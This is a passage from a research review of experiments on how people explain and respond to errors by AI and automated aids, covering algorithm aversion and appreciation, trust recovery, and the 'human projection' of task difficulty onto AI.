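The difference between 0.05 and 0.41 is also weak evidence. It only just reached statistical significance, and van Maanen appears to have treated the 40 students' ratings after each of the two blocks as 80 independent answers, which makes a result look stronger than it is. Because no student had a human adviser, the experiment cannot show whether people judge machines more harshly than they judge other people or are just kinder to themselves than to anyone else.

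The experiment also does not show which of the opposed predictions is right. The aid outperformed the students who predicted first, who were right only a little over half the time on their own. But these students knew the aid would often be wrong, so its errors were hardly unexpected, unlike the failures that Feather and Simon's participants attributed to luck.

Students also underestimated the aid's accuracy, by 7 percentage points after the first block and 8 after the second. They underestimated their own by 5 points after the first block, but not by a statistically significant amount after the second. Van Maanen suggests that students were less forgiving of the aid because they were less inclined to blame its errors on temporary and uncontrollable causes. This is plausible, but he did not test it.

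He tested what predicted students' choices when they disagreed with the aid. Those who made their own prediction first thought the aid was 14.5 points more accurate than they were, yet sided with it in only 52% of disagreements. They were more likely to keep their own answer if they trusted themselves more relative to the aid, felt less responsible for the result, or understood their own reasoning better than the aid's. These three factors explained 38% of the variation in their choices. The analysis left out the causes students gave for errors, so the experiment doesn't show that those explanations changed how much anyone relied on the aid.

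### Telling people why a system errs

Researchers can study the effect of an explanation more directly by supplying one. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) asked students to look for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain, with help from an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable one unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation made students trust and rely on the aid more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

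Weiner's theory does not obviously predict this. A reason why an aid might err today will probably still apply tomorrow, and a lasting cause should lower expectations. Perhaps students who got no explanation imagined a problem worse than the one explained, such as an aid that could fail on any picture. Or perhaps people are more comfortable with a system they think they understand. That would fit the TNO experiment, in which students relied more on whichever reasoning they felt they understood.

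van Maanen advises designers to make the sources of error visible, and cites the finding that explanations increase trust. But the same finding is a reason for caution, because an explanation can also persuade people to rely on a bad aid. What the doctor needs is an explanation that helps to identify doubtful answers. "The system often misreads children's scans" would do that, while "computers sometimes make mistakes" would only make the doctor feel better about an error.

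The effect also seems to depend on the cause the system gives. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Kim and Song in which human-like agents regained more trust when they blamed themselves for a mistake, while machine-like agents regained more when they blamed circumstances. It also cites research in which admitting an internal fault, such as a failed module, preserved trust better than shifting the blame. These experiments show which explanations people respond well to, but not what cause people would have named if the system had offered no explanation.

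### Causes people mention themselves

Ashktorab and colleagues also collected comments in participants' own words, in an experiment on how chatbots should apologise. They showed 162 online participants three conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake and a user called Alice noticed. In one, the chatbot gave her the wrong time for a reservation because of a time-zone error. In another, it suggested nursing or teaching when she said she liked solving problems and working in teams, and she asked whether it would have told a boy the same. In the third, it recommended an article that did not exist.

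Participants chose between different apologies. They also rated how angry each mistake would make them, whether they would stop using the chatbot and whether they would trust its next answer, and they explained their reactions. The researchers sorted these comments into categories, some of which name a cause or something close to one:

| Explanation | Wrong time | Biased advice | Invented article |
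|---|---|---|---|
| The user's input or behaviour | 11.8% | 10.3% | 4.1% |
| Missing or outdated knowledge | 10.8% | – | – |
| Flaws in the training data | – | 9.2% | – |
| Faulty programming | – | 11.8% | – |
| AI can make mistakes (accepted limitation) | – | – | 20.1% |

A dash means the researchers reported no such category for that mistake. Most other comments were about how serious the mistake was or whether the participant would trust the chatbot again. For example, 40% described the biased advice as a minor error.

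None of the categories is chance, which fits Weiner's finding that people seldom mention luck. But the researchers asked for reactions rather than causes, so participants might have agreed that a mistake was due to chance if someone had suggested it. Participants may also have picked up causes from the apologies. One apology for the biased advice blamed stereotypes in the chatbot's training data, so some participants who blamed the training data may have been repeating it.

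Participants were more willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after it gave a wrong time than after it gave biased advice or invented an article. The causes people named could explain this, since missing information might be available next time, while inventing sources looks like a permanent weakness. But the mistakes also differed in other ways, such as how offensive they were, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the perceived cause.

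One participant said they would not be angry about the article the chatbot invented, because "it's one mistake", but would probably stop using the chatbot because they "would expect it to make a mistake again". A person can forgive an error and still attribute it to a weakness in the system rather than to chance, and so expect the same failure again.

In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (Vu, Shi and Hsu, 2026), two students attributed a tutor's mistake to the kind of tutor they thought had made it. In the experiment, 27 computer science students each had two tutoring sessions by text chat. They believed that one tutor was human and the other was an AI, but the same person wrote the messages in both. When the supposed AI accepted a description of some code that was the opposite of the truth, one student said the mistake was "expected", because AI "doesn't remember a lot". When the tutor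 presented as human marked a correct answer wrong and then noticed the error, another student said, "We humans make mistakes."

Both students were tolerant, but one attributed a person's slip to a weakness of AI. These are only anecdotes, and Vu and colleagues found no consistent difference in how students reacted to the two tutors' mistakes. A mistake made students think less of either tutor, but they usually explained it away or played it down, especially if the tutor corrected it.

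### Fear of a worse error

How people respond to an error may also depend on the kind of error they expect next. Escoe, Vanbergen and Irmak (2022), in *To Err is (Not) Human*, argue that people believe AI makes fewer errors than humans do but is as likely to make a severe error as a slight one. They suggest that people learn this from using computers, whose answers can be wildly wrong as easily as slightly wrong.

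Someone with this belief could reasonably avoid a system that makes fewer errors. Suppose the radiologists make 100 errors in 1,000 scans, 5 of them severe, while the system makes 20, 10 of them severe. The radiologists do less harm overall if a severe error is more than 17 times as harmful as a slight one.

To find out whether people believe this, the researchers showed participants two graphs of errors and asked which was more typical of an AI. One graph showed many errors, most of them slight. The other showed fewer errors, with slight and severe ones about equally common. Most participants chose the second graph for a robot surgeon, and most chose it for a driverless car. But anyone who merely thought that machines err less often also had a reason to choose that graph, since it showed fewer errors.

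In another of their experiments, participants preferred a human to an AI for removing their appendix, where severe errors were possible, but had no preference between the two for an abdominal X-ray, where only minor errors were possible. This fits the belief, although people might want a human surgeon for other reasons. Participants were also more averse to an AI delivering an expensive item than a cheap one.

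Escoe and colleagues studied what people expect of AI in general and did not ask them to explain an error they had just seen. Still, chance would be a poor excuse for a machine's error if people believe that the size of each error is random, because a slight misreading could be followed by a dangerous one. The doctor could accept that the error was due to chance and still stop using the system.

### Do users dismiss errors as noise?

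There is little direct evidence that people excuse a superior system's errors as random. Feather and Simon showed that surprise makes people more inclined to blame luck, but they studied how people explain their own failures. The TNO experiment is the only machine study described here in which people rated how temporary the cause of an error was, and its aid was wrong three times in ten. None of the machine studies tested whether people attribute a failure to chance when the system has an excellent record.

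Such an experiment should ask doctors how likely the system is to fail on the same scan again, on another child's scan and on an adult's. Their answers would show whether they suspect chance, an isolated fault or a capability gap. Asking only whether the cause was temporary or lasting would not be enough. A system that fails at random on 2% of scans has a lasting tendency to make unpredictable errors, so a doctor who understood it perfectly could give either answer. Some participants should judge a human expert with the same record, to show whether people treat machines differently.

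Watching what people do cannot replace asking these questions, because a doctor who keeps following the system after an error may think the error was a fluke or may not have noticed it.

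## Loss of confidence after a visible error

The best-known experiments on errors by systems that outperform people recorded how people acted after the errors but not how they explained them. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who had watched a statistical model make predictions were less willing to bet on it than people who had not, even though the model predicted better than they did. Similarly, a doctor who sees an X-ray system misread a scan might go back to reading scans alone.

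### A preference for the worse forecaster

Dietvorst and colleagues use "algorithm aversion" to mean choosing a human forecaster over a better algorithm, where an algorithm is any evidence-based formula or rule for making forecasts. A doctor who sensibly avoids a system that reads scans worse than they do is therefore not algorithm averse. A doctor who dislikes a good system but follows it anyway is not algorithm averse either, because the term describes a choice.

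Many writers use "algorithm aversion" more loosely, for a general dislike of algorithms. There is some evidence of this dislike. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a later paper by the same team, cites a survey of 149 professional forecasters, many of whom did not use algorithms or gave them too little weight. But people can ignore an algorithm for reasons unrelated to its mistakes. The 2015 experiments measured only how people's choices change after they have watched an algorithm perform.

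### Betting on a model or on oneself

In the first of five studies, 361 people in a university laboratory played admissions officers. They read real business students' application details, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted each student's percentile among their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same information.

The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice predictions and saw the right answer after each. Another saw the model's predictions for 15 students, with the right answers. A third group made their own predictions and saw the model's as well, and a control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students, at $1 for each prediction within 5 percentiles of the truth. They had to use the same forecaster for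 all ten.

For Studies 3a and 3b, the researchers recruited 410 and 1,036 people online and gave them a different task. Participants ranked US states from 1 to 50 by how many airline passengers had departed from them in 2011, using facts such as population and the number of major airports. They practised on ten states and then bet on one. Study 4 returned to the business students, but participants chose between the model and another person's predictions. (Everyone in Study 2 saw both forecasters, because the researchers wanted to know whether people who had seen both would still bet on themselves in a larger sample and under different payment rules.)

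The model did better than people in every study, with people making 15–29% more error on the student task and 90–97% more on the airline task. Yet in all four studies that made the comparison, participants who had seen the model perform chose it significantly less often than those who had not. Seeing a human make mistakes did not make participants significantly less likely to choose the human.

Seeing the model outperform the human forecaster did not prevent this loss of confidence. Across the five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, 741 participants saw both forecasters, and for 610 of them the model had the smaller average error. In Studies 1, 3b and 4, participants who saw the model do better were significantly less likely to choose it than those who had not seen it perform at all. In Study 3a the difference was in the same direction but not significant (p = .111).

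The effect was also weaker where the model's lead was larger. The correlation between seeing the model win and betting against it, calculated from the published statistics, was about 0.29 in Study 1 and 0.15 in Study 4, but only 0.09 and 0.11 in the two airline studies (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). People may therefore give some weight to how much better a model is, though the airline studies also differed in other ways, such as using online participants.

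### How often the model was wrong

The model in the student task was far less accurate than a system that is right 98 times in 100. Its predictions were off by about 23 percentiles on average, and only 18% fell within 5 percentiles of the truth. A participant who watched it make predictions for 15 students would typically have seen it miss by more than 5 percentiles 12 times.

Losing confidence in such a model was reasonable. Participants in the Study 1 control group guessed that it would be within 5 percentiles 47% of the time. Those who had watched only the model guessed 28%, which was closer to the truth. The control group also greatly overestimated themselves, expecting to hit the target 37% of the time when participants actually managed 14%. People who expect to be right 37% of the time and see the model succeed half as often have good reason to bet on themselves, but they are mistaken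 about their own ability.

That does not explain the choices of people who saw both forecasters, but the model's lead on the student task was hard to see. At the success rates in the paid rounds, the model would hit the target 2.7 times in 15 and the participant 2.1 times. The lead on the airline task was much easier to see. In Study 3b, the researchers asked how many of the 50 states each forecaster would rank exactly right:

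| | Model | Participant |
|---|---|---|
| Average guess with no experience | 30.4 | 16.7 |
| Average guess after seeing both perform | 15.8 | 8.6 |
| Actual number | 6.0 | 2.2 |

Experience roughly halved people's expectations of both forecasters, so by this measure they learned as much from their own mistakes as from the model's.

The results differed when the researchers asked participants to rate their general confidence from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot). In Study 1, average confidence in the model was 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among those who had watched only the model. Participants' confidence in themselves was 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 after they had practised, which was not a significant difference. In Study 4, where the human was someone else, confidence in that person did fall significantly. People may make allowances for themselves rather than for humans in general.

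Dietvorst and colleagues calculated that lower confidence in the model accounted for part of the change in people's bets, while confidence in the human did not. But participants rated their confidence after choosing how to bet, so some may have rated the model lower to justify their choice.

### The perfect automation schema

People might lose confidence in machines quickly because they expect machines to work flawlessly, an expectation called the perfect automation schema. A single error is enough to contradict it. People don't usually expect other people to be flawless, so a human error reduces their trust less. If this explanation is right, people should trust a machine more than a person before an error and less afterwards.

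The airline participants expected too much of the model, but their guess of 30 states out of 50 was far short of perfection. In every group asked, participants thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, so the hope of a perfect answer does not explain why some bet on themselves. Even among the Study 3b participants who believed this, a smaller share bet on the model after seeing it perform (55%) than without seeing it (63%).

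In 2022, researchers tested the schema in three experiments with different tasks: assessing loans, estimating the amount of malignant cells in simulated X-rays, and checking containers at a simulated chemical plant. Participants received recommendations from what they believed was an AI, an ordinary decision support system or a human expert. Half of them saw one obviously wrong recommendation and the rest saw only correct ones. Their average ratings of trust were:

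| Task | Human expert | AI | Decision support system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 84.7 | 76.4 | 78.3 |
| X-rays | 82.6 | 65.7 | 69.6 |
| Chemical plant | 78.8 | 66.8 | 67.1 |

Seeing an error lowered trust on the X-ray and chemical plant tasks, and the drop on the loan task just missed statistical significance. But on the loan and X-ray tasks, the error lowered trust in the machines no more than trust in the human. Participants trusted the human more whether or not they saw an error. This looks like a general dislike of algorithms rather than a special intolerance of their mistakes.

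Even that dislike depended on the participant's position. When participants imagined applying for a loan themselves, they were more willing to be judged by either machine than by a person. The researchers point out that earlier studies had not presented the human helper as an expert, which may be why people in those studies trusted the machine more at first. The researchers also could not be sure participants believed what they were told about who was helping them.

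### What a changed bet shows about the cause

Someone who stops betting on a model may have decided that it has a capability gap, such as failing to recognise a promising student with an unusual background. They may instead have decided that its predictions are noisier than they thought for every student. Or they may have no opinion about what is wrong with the model and simply think they can do better.

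As with the X-ray system, these beliefs justify different choices, and only the belief that one is better overall is a reason to abandon the model completely. But Dietvorst and colleagues made participants choose one forecaster for every paid prediction, so anyone who suspected that the model handled unusual students badly could not judge those students themselves and use the model for the rest. A participant's choice to reject the model therefore doesn't show which belief they held.

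Participants' answers to other questions suggest that all three beliefs were present. On the student task, they thought humans were better than the model at finding underappreciated candidates and at treating each student individually, which suggests they suspected a gap. They did not think humans were better at treating each state individually. In Study 3b, participants who had seen the model perform thought it was more likely to make a really bad estimate than did those who had not, which would be expected if seeing it perform made them consider it noisier.

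Study 2 shows that people can become less willing to use a model without changing their opinion of it. Participants who earned money for any prediction within 20 percentiles, an easier target, were less likely to choose the model than those with other payment rules. They were no less confident in the model but more confident in themselves.

Participants also thought that people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If a machine cannot learn, its faults will last, so this belief would make even one error seem like a bad sign. In seven preregistered studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) traced consumers' avoidance of algorithmic advice to the often mistaken assumption that algorithms cannot learn from their mistakes. Correcting the assumption seems to reduce this avoidance. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports five studies with 1,167 people,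 in which participants made more use of algorithms that carried a "learning" label.

Some people may avoid an algorithm without drawing any conclusion about its faults. In Dietvorst's experiments, most participants who were equally confident in the model and the human chose to bet on the human. Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, uses an economic model to show that people may avoid a good algorithm because following it would reveal something about their own ability. A doctor who thinks an X-ray system is excellent might still override it for fear of seeming unable to read scans. This fear could not easily explain the bets in Dietvorst's experiments, where participants had little reason to worry about their professional reputations. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024) lists other possible motives, including the wish to stay in control and moral objections.

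### When people prefer the algorithm

People who have not seen an algorithm make mistakes often prefer it to a person. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them advice and let them guess again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below the truth, but the researchers told some participants that it came from other people and the rest that it came from an algorithm. They measured how far each participant moved towards the advice:

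weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Someone who guesses 143 pounds, receives advice of 163 and changes the guess to 153 has moved halfway to the advice, a weight of 0.5. The average weight was 0.45 when people thought the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people. Logg and colleagues also found a preference for algorithmic advice when participants predicted the popularity of songs and whether two people would be attracted to each other. When they asked 119 academic researchers to predict the result for attraction, the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

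Logg and colleagues also repeated the control condition of Dietvorst's Study 3a, in which participants bet on a forecaster without seeing any past performance. This time, 66% chose the algorithm over themselves, while 88% of a separate group chose it over another participant. Some apparent aversion to algorithms may therefore be overconfidence, since participants were more likely to pick themselves over the algorithm than to pick someone else over it.

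These results are compatible with Dietvorst's. None of Logg's participants saw the algorithm make a mistake, and Dietvorst's participants also tended to prefer the model, or had no clear preference, until they saw it perform. Both sets of results fit the example of a doctor who is willing to follow the X-ray system at first but becomes less willing after seeing it make an error.

Experts may be less willing than other people to take an algorithm's advice even before they see it make an error. Logg and colleagues gave the same forecasting questions to 301 members of the public and 70 people who worked in US national security. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's because they ignored more of it.

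Several recent meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, find that people's preferences vary widely. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a random person rating AI would give a lower score than a random person rating a human about 56% of the time. Zehnle and colleagues argue that the aversion depends heavily on context and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. *From Tools to Agents*, which combines 287 results, also reports a small but shrinking reluctance to accept AI.

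*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combines 163 studies and finds that people prefer AI by 0.27 standard deviations in some conditions and humans by 0.50 in others, depending on how capable they think the AI is and whether the task calls for personal treatment. The 163 studies include Dietvorst's, but a study can compare attitudes to AI and humans without showing anyone an error, so these averages measure general preferences rather than how much confidence people lose after seeing an error.

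### Whether trust comes back

The loss of trust after errors can be permanent or temporary, depending on how inaccurate the system was at first. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, had people identify the dominant colour in a display over 300 trials, with recommendations from an automated aid. For one group, the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100%, but trust fell over the course of the experiment. For another group, the aid started at 70% accuracy, and trust rose as the aid improved.

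People who have decided that an aid is bad may attribute its later successes to luck, much as Feather and Simon's confident participants attributed failure to bad luck. Rittenberg and colleagues did not test this. They recommend only that people wait until an automated system is reliable enough before using it. The X-ray system's reliability is well above 70% from the start, so the doctor's trust should have a good chance of recovering after an error if the next scans go well. The experiment does not show how many correct answers that would take.

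Early experience of a system working properly does not fully protect trust from later errors. *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust* describes an experiment on displays that automated vehicles use to signal to pedestrians. Participants' average trust in the displays rose from 4.75 to 5.32 after they encountered one that worked properly, then fell to 4.04, below its starting level, after they had also encountered malfunctions. Pedestrians have good reason to react strongly, since a wrong signal that it is safe to cross could be fatal.

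Designers can try to limit the loss of confidence, for example by explaining why a system errs. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025) combines 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion and finds a small but significant average benefit.

### Equal mistakes by people and machines

Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence more quickly in an algorithm than in a human after seeing them make the same mistake. But in their experiments, the algorithm's mistakes were usually smaller than the humans'. The experiments also varied only whether people saw the algorithm perform, and everyone who did saw it make errors. To find out how much the errors themselves matter, researchers have to control their size.

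The experiments in *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* told participants how large an AI or human forecaster's previous error had been. Aversion to the AI disappeared as its error became smaller or the human's became larger. Participants abandoned the AI when its error was larger than the one they expected from a human, but not when they learned that both had made the same error, or just because the AI did worse than they had expected. That counts against the perfect automation schema, which implies that falling short of expectations is enough to make people abandon an AI. It also fits Dietvorst's first study, in which people who had watched only the model saw it do worse than they expected to do themselves.

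People can judge a machine's error more harshly than a person's without abandoning the machine. In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025), 594 people read about a college that tested its admissions process. Either an admissions officer or an algorithm had to review 100 former students and pick out the 30 who had failed to graduate, and missed 16 of them. Participants rated how serious the error was and how much it concerned them, from 1 to 6. When they had read that people normally made such decisions, the average rating was 5.01 for the algorithm and 4.23 for the officer. When they had read that algorithms normally made them, it was 4.91 for the algorithm and 4.60 for the officer.

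Part of the reason people judge machines more harshly may therefore be that they distrust whatever is unusual. But the difference shrank mainly because participants became stricter with the officer; they hardly became more forgiving of the algorithm. As more hospitals use AI, doctors may become less tolerant of each other's errors without becoming much more tolerant of the system's.

People's loss of confidence may depend more on how obvious an error is than on who made it. In *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman report four experiments on blatant mistakes, which even people with little expertise can confidently recognise. Participants avoided an algorithm more after a blatant mistake than after one that was just as wrong but harder to spot, and they responded similarly to blatant mistakes by another person.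 In a direct replication of an influential earlier study, the researchers found signs that blatant mistakes contributed to algorithm aversion there too.

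## Mistakes on tasks that people find easy

If the X-ray system misses a case of pneumonia that any medical student would spot, the doctor will probably worry more than if it had misread a faint, ambiguous shadow. One reason is that the doctor can be certain the obvious miss is a mistake, as with the blatant mistakes that Müller-Trede and colleagues studied. But the obvious miss would still seem worse if a later test proved both readings wrong. Good radiologists also misread ambiguous scans, but they hardly ever miss obvious cases, so an obvious miss is a good reason to doubt a radiologist. It is an equally good reason to doubt a machine only if the same scans are hard for the machine.

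### The ability model

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) describes this kind of reasoning with an "ability model", in which the chance of success rises with the performer's ability and falls with the task's difficulty. The model also assumes that strong and weak performers differ in a way that makes failure on an easy task better evidence of low ability than failure on a hard one, and success on a hard task better evidence of high ability than success on an easy one.

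Some made-up failure rates for radiologists show how this works:

| | Strong radiologist fails | Weak radiologist fails | One failure favours "weak" by |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy scan** | 2% | 30% | 15 to 1 |
| **Hard scan** | 40% | 80% | 2 to 1 |

If the doctor thinks there is a 10% chance that a new colleague is weak (odds of 1 to 9), one failure on an easy scan raises that chance to about 63% (15 to 9), while one failure on a hard scan raises it only to 18% (2 to 9). Success is more informative on a hard scan than on an easy one. The strong radiologist reads 60% of hard scans correctly and the weak one 20%, so a success on a hard scan favours "strong" by 3 to 1. A success on an easy scan favours "strong" by only 1.4 to 1, because both usually get easy scans right.

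People who design school tests use the same model to estimate pupils' ability. In its simplest form, the chance of success is

1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

where ability and difficulty are numbers on the same scale. If the strong performer is 3 points above the weak one, a failure favours "weak" by nearly 20 to 1 on the very easiest tasks. On tasks so hard that both almost always fail, the ratio is close to 1 to 1 and a failure reveals almost nothing. (The February 2025 version of the paper prints the condition on failure rates with its inequality reversed, but the researchers' predictions need it this way round.)

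### Human projection

Scans that are hard for people may not be hard for a machine. Suppose a strong system fails on 5% of scans and a weak one on 30%, however easy or hard people find them. Any failure is then six times as likely if the system is weak. A doctor who applies the radiologists' figures will use a ratio of 15 for easy scans and 2 for hard ones, and so will overreact to failures on easy scans and underreact to failures on hard ones. If the doctor starts with a 10% chance that the system is weak, either failure should raise it to 40%, but the doctor will raise it to 63% after a failure on an easy scan and 18% after a failure on a hard one.

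The same doctor will also be too impressed when the system reads a hard scan correctly. That success favours "strong" by only 1.4 to 1 (95% against 70%), but the doctor will treat it as 3 to 1. The habit can therefore make people trust a system too much as well as too little.

Dreyfuss and Raux call this habit human projection: assuming that what is hard or easy for people is hard or easy for an AI system. They allow for degrees of it:

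perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

Here λ runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (full projection). The formula comes from imagining someone who has a rough idea of which tasks are hard for the AI and adjusts it towards which tasks are hard for people. The rougher the idea, the larger λ becomes. People seem to project their preferences too. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports that people project their own choices onto AI about as strongly as onto other people, although they predict other people's choices much more accurately.

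### Aids that miss obvious targets

Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) tested how people respond when an automated aid makes mistakes on easy tasks. Participants searched for targets with an aid that missed some, either on easy trials or on difficult ones. Those whose aid erred on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on difficult trials. They also became more willing to report a target and performed worse overall. In a second experiment, some aids erred only on difficult trials and others erred on easy ones as well. Errors on easy trials again reduced agreement on difficult trials, and it made little difference whether the aid missed targets or raised false alarms.

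In the first experiment, the aid missed easy targets but not difficult ones, so participants were wrong to distrust it on the difficult trials too. They behaved as if anyone who fails at something easy must be worse at something hard. But they may also have noticed the easy errors more readily, because they could easily see those targets themselves.

A later experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues had a similar result. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in that experiment thought a predictive model was less accurate when it made errors on tasks labeled "easy" than when it made them on tasks labeled "difficult" or "impossible".

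An apparently obvious mistake may also make people ignore the next piece of advice. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) looks at cases where a participant was at least 90% sure of something, received contrary advice from an AI and hardly changed their mind. On the next task, participants adjusted their estimates in 10.7% of these cases, compared with 22.0% of other cases. This is only suggestive, because most of the cases came from people who rarely adjust their estimates. The AI may also have been right in some of them, since the participant's confidence was the only sign that its advice was wrong.

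### Predicting ChatGPT's answers

Dreyfuss and Raux told participants whether each answer was right, so errors could not go unnoticed. They took 414 multiple-choice maths problems from TIMSS, an international test of school pupils, and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong online. ChatGPT 3.5, which they tested in August 2023, solved 82% of the problems, compared with 67% for the average person, but it failed on about a fifth of them at every level of difficulty. How hard people found a problem explained only 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's results.

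In the first part of a prediction experiment, participants tried ten problems and estimated the chance that another performer had solved each one. The other performer was a random person for 222 participants and ChatGPT for 911. The average estimates for ChatGPT were about 90% on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, compared with 85% and 30% for a random person. The estimates for ChatGPT were too high on easy problems and too low on hard ones.

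Each extra percentage point of difficulty lowered participants' estimates by 0.32 points for ChatGPT and 0.66 points for a person. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people, the drop for a person was 0.35 points, almost the same as for ChatGPT. Participants may therefore have pictured ChatGPT as a person who is very good at maths, rather than only partly projecting human difficulty onto AI.

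The second part tested how a single result changes expectations. Participants estimated a performer's chance of solving a hard problem, learned whether the same performer had solved a different problem from either the easiest or the hardest tenth, and estimated again. As the ability model predicts, expectations of ChatGPT fell more after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one, and rose more after it solved a hard problem than after it solved an easy one.

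The difference between easy and hard failures was fairly small, though. The easy and hard problems that ChatGPT failed were 68 points apart in difficulty. The researchers' estimate of 0.076 per point implies that the drops in expectations differed by about 5 percentage points, compared with equivalent figures of 11 for a person's failures and 13 for ChatGPT's successes. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest this may be because participants always had to predict the result of a hard problem. A failure on a similarly hard problem was more relevant to that prediction, which may have offset some of the effect of ability. Even so, the experiment gives more reason to worry that people are too impressed by AI's successes on hard problems than that they are too shocked by its mistakes on easy ones.

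### All or nothing

If everyone's ability lies on a single scale, a system that beats people at one kind of task must beat them at the others too. Someone who fully projects human difficulty onto AI will therefore want to use it for everything or for nothing. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that, in their model, such a person never settles on dividing the work between people and AI, even when that would be best. Using AI for nothing is always stable, because a person who doesn't use it sees no evidence that it is better.

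The researchers tested the idea with two sets of maths problems. People solved 78% of one set and 23% of the other, while the AI solved 66% of each. Participants assigned 60 practice problems, one at a time, to a person or the AI and saw whether their choice succeeded. They then decided who would solve ten more problems of each kind. The best decision was to give the easy ones to people and the hard ones to the AI.

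For 59 participants, the AI was "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. For another 58, it was a "black box", and the instructions avoided any comparison with a human. The researchers expected the neutral presentation to reduce projection. In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI every problem, compared with 15% in the black-box group. The share who made the best decision was 55% in the Morgan group and 73% in the black-box group. About a tenth of each group did something else, so the neutral presentation seems to have encouraged people to divide the work rather than avoid the AI altogether.

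Most people in the Morgan group still divided the work correctly, which someone who projected fully would not have done. The mistake also did little harm, since giving the AI all 20 problems would produce 13.2 right answers on average, compared with 14.4 with the best division and 10.1 with people alone.

The evidence that a neutral presentation improves decisions is weaker than the evidence that it reduces overuse. In an earlier round with 309 participants, people in the black-box group were less likely to give the AI all the problems, but no more likely to make the best decision. The researchers believe that many participants had misjudged which problems people found hard. For the second round, they told participants that one set of problems was at grade-school level and the other at high-school level.

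Dreyfuss and Raux also work out what happens if the AI keeps improving. People who project start using it later than they should, because its failures on easy tasks put them off. Once they start, they use it even for tasks that people still do better. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that projection could help explain why some experiments find aversion to algorithms and others find appreciation.

### Answers to the wrong question

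Useless answers can differ in how much they resemble something a person would say. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches a parent's question to one in a stock of prepared questions, whose answers people have checked, so it typically errs by giving a sound answer to the wrong question. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, Dewey might explain where in the car to install one, or discuss brands of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

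The researchers found five pairs of real conversations in which two users had asked the same thing in different words and received equally useless answers. In each pair, parents had judged one misunderstanding more likely to come from a reasonable human. The researchers then showed 905 current or expectant parents three good answers followed by two bad ones. The bad answers were the more reasonable misunderstandings for 451 participants and the less reasonable ones for the other 454.

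Participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% more after the unreasonable errors than after the reasonable ones. At the end, participants could choose a link to Dewey or to a collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen reasonable errors, 49% chose Dewey, compared with 39% of those who had seen unreasonable ones. Far fewer asked it anything in the next three weeks, about 15 people (3.3%) in the first group and about 6 (1.3%) in the second.

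The researchers think participants read too much into the odd errors, because Dewey is usually right. But its good record does not show that odd errors are uninformative. Worse chatbots might mismatch questions more wildly, in which case an odd answer would be a sign of a worse chatbot. To find out, researchers would have to compare the errors of several chatbots of different quality. A parent who gets advice on installing car seats also has more reason to hope that rewording the question will help than one who gets advice on baby food, who may decide that Dewey does not understand questions at all.

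### When people see successes as well

Anthis and colleagues expected mistakes on easy tasks to reduce people's use of an AI tool more than mistakes on hard tasks, but found no significant difference. Their 577 participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams, the simplest of which had three boxes in a row. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

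Average bids fell from 27 cents among people who had seen one error to 21 cents among those who had seen five. But bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy tasks and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that could well be due to chance. Errors on easy tasks had slightly more effect on how useful participants expected AI to be in general. They also reduced bids among people who had seen five errors and who rarely read or watch anything about AI.

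One possible explanation is that everyone saw the tool attempt the same ten diagrams, and a tool that failed on the three simplest had also succeeded on the three most complex. In the simplest form of the ability model, these results cancel out exactly, because estimated ability depends only on how many of the tasks a performer gets right, not on which ones. A participant could therefore assume that the tool finds the same diagrams hard as people do, and still bid the same amount whether it failed on the simplest or the most complex. With the failure rates in the radiologist example, the results cancel only partly. An easy failure and a hard success together favour "weak" by 5 to 1, while a hard failure and an easy success favour it by 1.4 to 1.

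Madhavan's participants also used an aid that was sometimes wrong. They may have given it less credit for being right about hard-to-find targets because someone who can't find a target may not notice that the aid was right about it.

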